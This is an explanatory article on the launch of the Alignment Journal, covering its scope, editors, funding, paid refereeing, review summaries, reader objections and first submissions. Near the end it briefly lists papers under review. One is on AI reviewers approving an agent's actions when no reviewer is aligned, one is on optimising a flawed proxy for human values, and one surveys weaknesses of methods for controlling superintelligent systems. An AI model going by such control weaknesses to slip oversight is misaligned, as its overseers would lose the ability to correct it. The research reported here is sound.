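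A forum post can get a lot of expert attention. In November 2025 an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for colleagues about a month earlier. In the post, evhub thanks 19 people for their comments, and readers left 100 more, while a conference paper typically gets about four reviews. But few posts are by well-known researchers at a leading company, and the new journal's founders say that less popular work often gets no careful expert reading.

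### What the founders think is missing

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national research agency, announced the journal in early 2026 in *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon*. They wanted to publish work that deserves more rigorous review than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for instance because it doesn't raise a benchmark score.

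*An Alignment Journal* (Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, April 2026) describes the shortcomings of existing venues for alignment research. Established journals publish some of it, but they are slow and their editors often don't know the field. Conferences are faster, but their referees are rushed and come from a limited pool. Workshops have weak quality control and don't give authors a formal publication.

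The founders don't say how many good alignment papers conferences have turned away. They write only that foundational work is "commonly reported to be under-served". NeurIPS's new guidance on theory papers and the opening of TMLR may also have made such work easier to publish. But neither guarantees referees who know alignment theory, which is probably the better argument for a specialist journal.

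### What it accepts

According to the Alignment Journal's statement of scope, the importance of a paper's claim should survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems, impossibility proofs, and conceptual arguments precise enough to be proved wrong would qualify. The editors want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain the failure.

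The editors judge papers on correctness, insight and value. To meet the value criterion, a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at that moment. TMLR requires only that some of its readers would be interested in the paper.

The journal's list of usual desk rejections covers much of what people in the field write. It includes tests of what a model can do or tends to do, if they come without a conceptual advance, and interpretability papers that report what researchers found inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. It also includes benchmarks and most position essays and surveys "without deep synthesis". The editors do welcome rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in leading AI systems, so some papers will be borderline. Even if the journal achieves its aims, much of the field's output could therefore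 remain on forums and company websites.

Every submission must already be available as a preprint under its authors' names, on arXiv or one of four similar sites. The journal makes an exception for types of paper that the appropriate site doesn't allow, which should cover surveys and position papers that arXiv rejects under its 2025 rule.

### Who runs it

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, by consensus until they adopt a formal system. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the philosopher Seth Lazar, and Benjamin Van Roy, who works at both Stanford and Google DeepMind. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to handle each paper, and the full board hears appeals. Riedel and MacKinlay, the managing editors, run operations and strategy.

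Seven senior researchers advise the journal but do not normally handle papers. They include Paul Christiano, who originated a widely used method of training models on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who works on AI safety at OpenAI. An adviser can agree to serve as ombudsman for complaints against the senior or managing editors, so that no editor judges a complaint about themselves.

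The journal's parent organisation is Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs a research fellowship. The founders expect the journal to become independent later. A donor fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed money, and Riedel's employer, NTT Research, gave in-kind support.

### How refereeing should work

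The Alignment Journal's founders expected to change their tentative April plans. Under those plans, the editors publicly announce each paper that passes the desk-rejection stage, and any researcher can volunteer to referee it. Referees know who the authors are, but the authors don't learn the referees' names during the discussion, which stays confidential. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the referees' names by default. If they reject it, the authors can make the discussion public, but the referees remain anonymous.

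Most machine learning venues hide authors' names from referees. The founders think hiding names is hopeless when preprints are so common and an LLM can guess who wrote a paper. They may be right for a small field where people recognise each other's work. But if referees can see names, a newcomer to alignment research would presumably face the same bias towards famous authors that the web search experiment found.

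Authors and referees may use LLMs freely, unlike those in NeurIPS's position-paper track. The founders thought a ban would be hard to enforce and preferred to use the tools. They were also considering buying an AI-written report on each paper, for $30 to $50, and showing it to referees only after they had posted their own reports.

### Paying referees

Referees at JMLR, TMLR and the big conferences work unpaid. The Alignment Journal pays them, with a bonus for finishing early. Riedel and colleagues expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per report, and gave a sample schedule. A referee would earn $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices, and double that for an excellent report. Each week saved on a four-week deadline would add $100, and writing a summary for readers would add $300. For a 20-page paper, the two cases they worked through come out like this:

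| | Ordinary report, one week early | Excellent report, two weeks early, with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | none | $500 |
| Early bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Summary | none | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Two excellent reports, each delivered two weeks early, plus one summary would cost $2,700. That is close to the $3,000 per paper that the founders consider reasonable, given their estimate that an American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. The scheme suits a small journal with donors, but NeurIPS would have spent about $24 million in 2025 if it had paid the ordinary rate, without bonuses, for four reports on each nine-page submission.

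The founders list several risks of paying referees. Money can weaken the motive to help for its own sake, referees may dispute an editor's judgement of their reports, and editors may favour their friends. Some of the people the founders most want as referees can't accept payment, including staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and many foreign students in the United States. They could direct the money to a charity, though the founders admit this is a weaker incentive. Paying by the page also gives an editor with a budget a reason to prefer short papers, which the founders think is mostly fair because long papers take longer to referee.

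The journal's evidence on paying referees so far comes from ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of alignment organised by its sister project, ILIAD. Referees could earn $200 for a useful report, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a summary, and each paper cost about $850. The first reports came in promptly, but referees were slow to reply once the conference was over. There was no unpaid group for comparison, so the prompt start could equally be due to the money or the conference deadline. As of April, the organisers had not yet paid anyone or asked the referees what they thought of the scheme.

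### A summary for readers

Readers learn from a journal's decision only that the referees found a paper good enough. The founders think this wastes most of the referees' work, so a referee will write a "review summary" to appear beside the authors' abstract. It should cover what the paper does, where it is weak and who would benefit from reading it, without giving an overall verdict. Authors needn't agree with the summary, but if they find it unacceptable and can't get it changed, they can withdraw the paper.

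These summaries can be candid. In one from ODYSSEY, Daniel Herrmann wrote about a paper by Abram Demski on when a decision-making rule would trust itself enough not to change. He said it clarified what makes a decision problem fair, but warned that the notation was dense, the theorems relied on strong assumptions and the proofs might disappoint readers expecting new mathematics. A newcomer would learn more from this summary than from a conference spotlight or a TMLR certification.

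The editors expected authors and referees to quarrel over the summaries, but they rarely did. That may not last if summaries start to affect hiring, because referees who work with an author have a reason to soften signed criticism. Referees can stay anonymous if the editor agrees.

### Why a journal

The founders had helped run a conference and knew its advantages. People meet, a common deadline gets everyone working, and organisers can require authors to review each other's papers. The founders chose a journal mainly because they wanted to publish papers continuously. Alignment has no series of conferences like machine learning's, so an author who missed a yearly meeting would have to wait a year for the next one.

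The journal's founders also wanted referees from neighbouring subjects such as economics, statistics and philosophy, who wouldn't be among a conference's authors. They share the critics' view that deadlines make refereeing careless, and hope to replace that pressure with bonuses for referees who report early and cut-off dates for prizes. A conference takes a lot of work to organise, and they can add one later.

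Speed is the hardest part to deliver. Riedel set a goal of publishing papers about a month after submission, but warned that it would take longer at first. The sample pay schedule gives referees four weeks for the first report alone, so meeting that goal would require early reports, quick revisions and an immediate decision. Even TMLR takes about three months to reach a decision.

A paper in the journal also counts as a formal publication, so its authors can't publish the same work at NeurIPS afterwards. They can submit an extended version of a conference paper to the journal, on the same terms as JMLR. The founders acknowledge that the journal's formal status may put off researchers who are wary of a new journal. A student whose university counts A* conference papers would give up a valuable publication for one that a hiring committee may not recognise.

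### Objections from readers

Readers on LessWrong, a forum closely linked to the Alignment Forum, questioned the journal's scope more than the decision to start one. One argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy. Riedel replied that it could referee only subjects for which it had a good editor, and that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new technical journal. The published scope includes moral philosophy and decision theory, but the journal would probably still reject an exploratory essay.

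Another reader thought "theoretical AI safety" would be a more accurate name, because some of the work in scope asks which systems are safe even if they don't share human values. A third asked about replications, and one of the organisers answered that the journal wouldn't take them at launch, to keep its focus narrow. The scope now includes refutations of published results, so the journal might accept a study that overturns a finding, but probably not one that confirms it.

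A commenter pointed to phrases in the announcement such as "counterfactually positive impact" and said that academics outside the LessWrong community might feel it wasn't addressed to them. Riedel promised plainer wording. The choice of editors may do more to reassure outsiders, since several are professors with reputations in mainstream machine learning.

Someone also asked what would happen if AI companies offered money in the hope of gaining prestige for their own kind of research. Riedel thought company funding would bring more risk of bias than it was worth, though he was open to donations from individual employees. Bias could also come from the board and its advisers, which include people who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In April the founders were still deciding on a conflict-of-interest policy.

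A reader proposed keeping out low-quality AI-written papers by having authors put down a deposit, which they would lose if referees judged the paper worthless. Riedel pointed instead to *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its fees and seems to manage with desk rejections. He expects the editors to reject bad papers by hand at first and doesn't know how soon they will need software.

### The first submissions

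In March, Riedel thought submissions might start in April at the earliest. The journal began by inviting selected authors. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. That month, the journal's website listed four papers under review and none published.

Three of the four papers prove theorems. One gives the conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another agent's actions even if no reviewer is fully aligned. Another models how bad the outcome can be when an AI system optimises an imperfect stand-in for human values. The third extends an earlier proof that a capable general agent must contain a model of its surroundings. The fourth paper surveys the weaknesses of 23 proposed methods for controlling a superintelligent system, from shutdown buttons to AI debate. It could be an early test of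 what counts as "deep synthesis".

The site also shows how many referees each paper has. Two papers needed two referees each and had none, one had one of two, and the survey had two of three. Having three of the nine referees needed would be a slow start if the papers had been waiting for weeks, but the site doesn't give dates. The founders had hoped that pay and open volunteering would solve the referee shortage that delays TMLR.

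They have promised to publish their turnaround times, referees' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community finds the journal useful. If they close it, the accepted papers will stay online.
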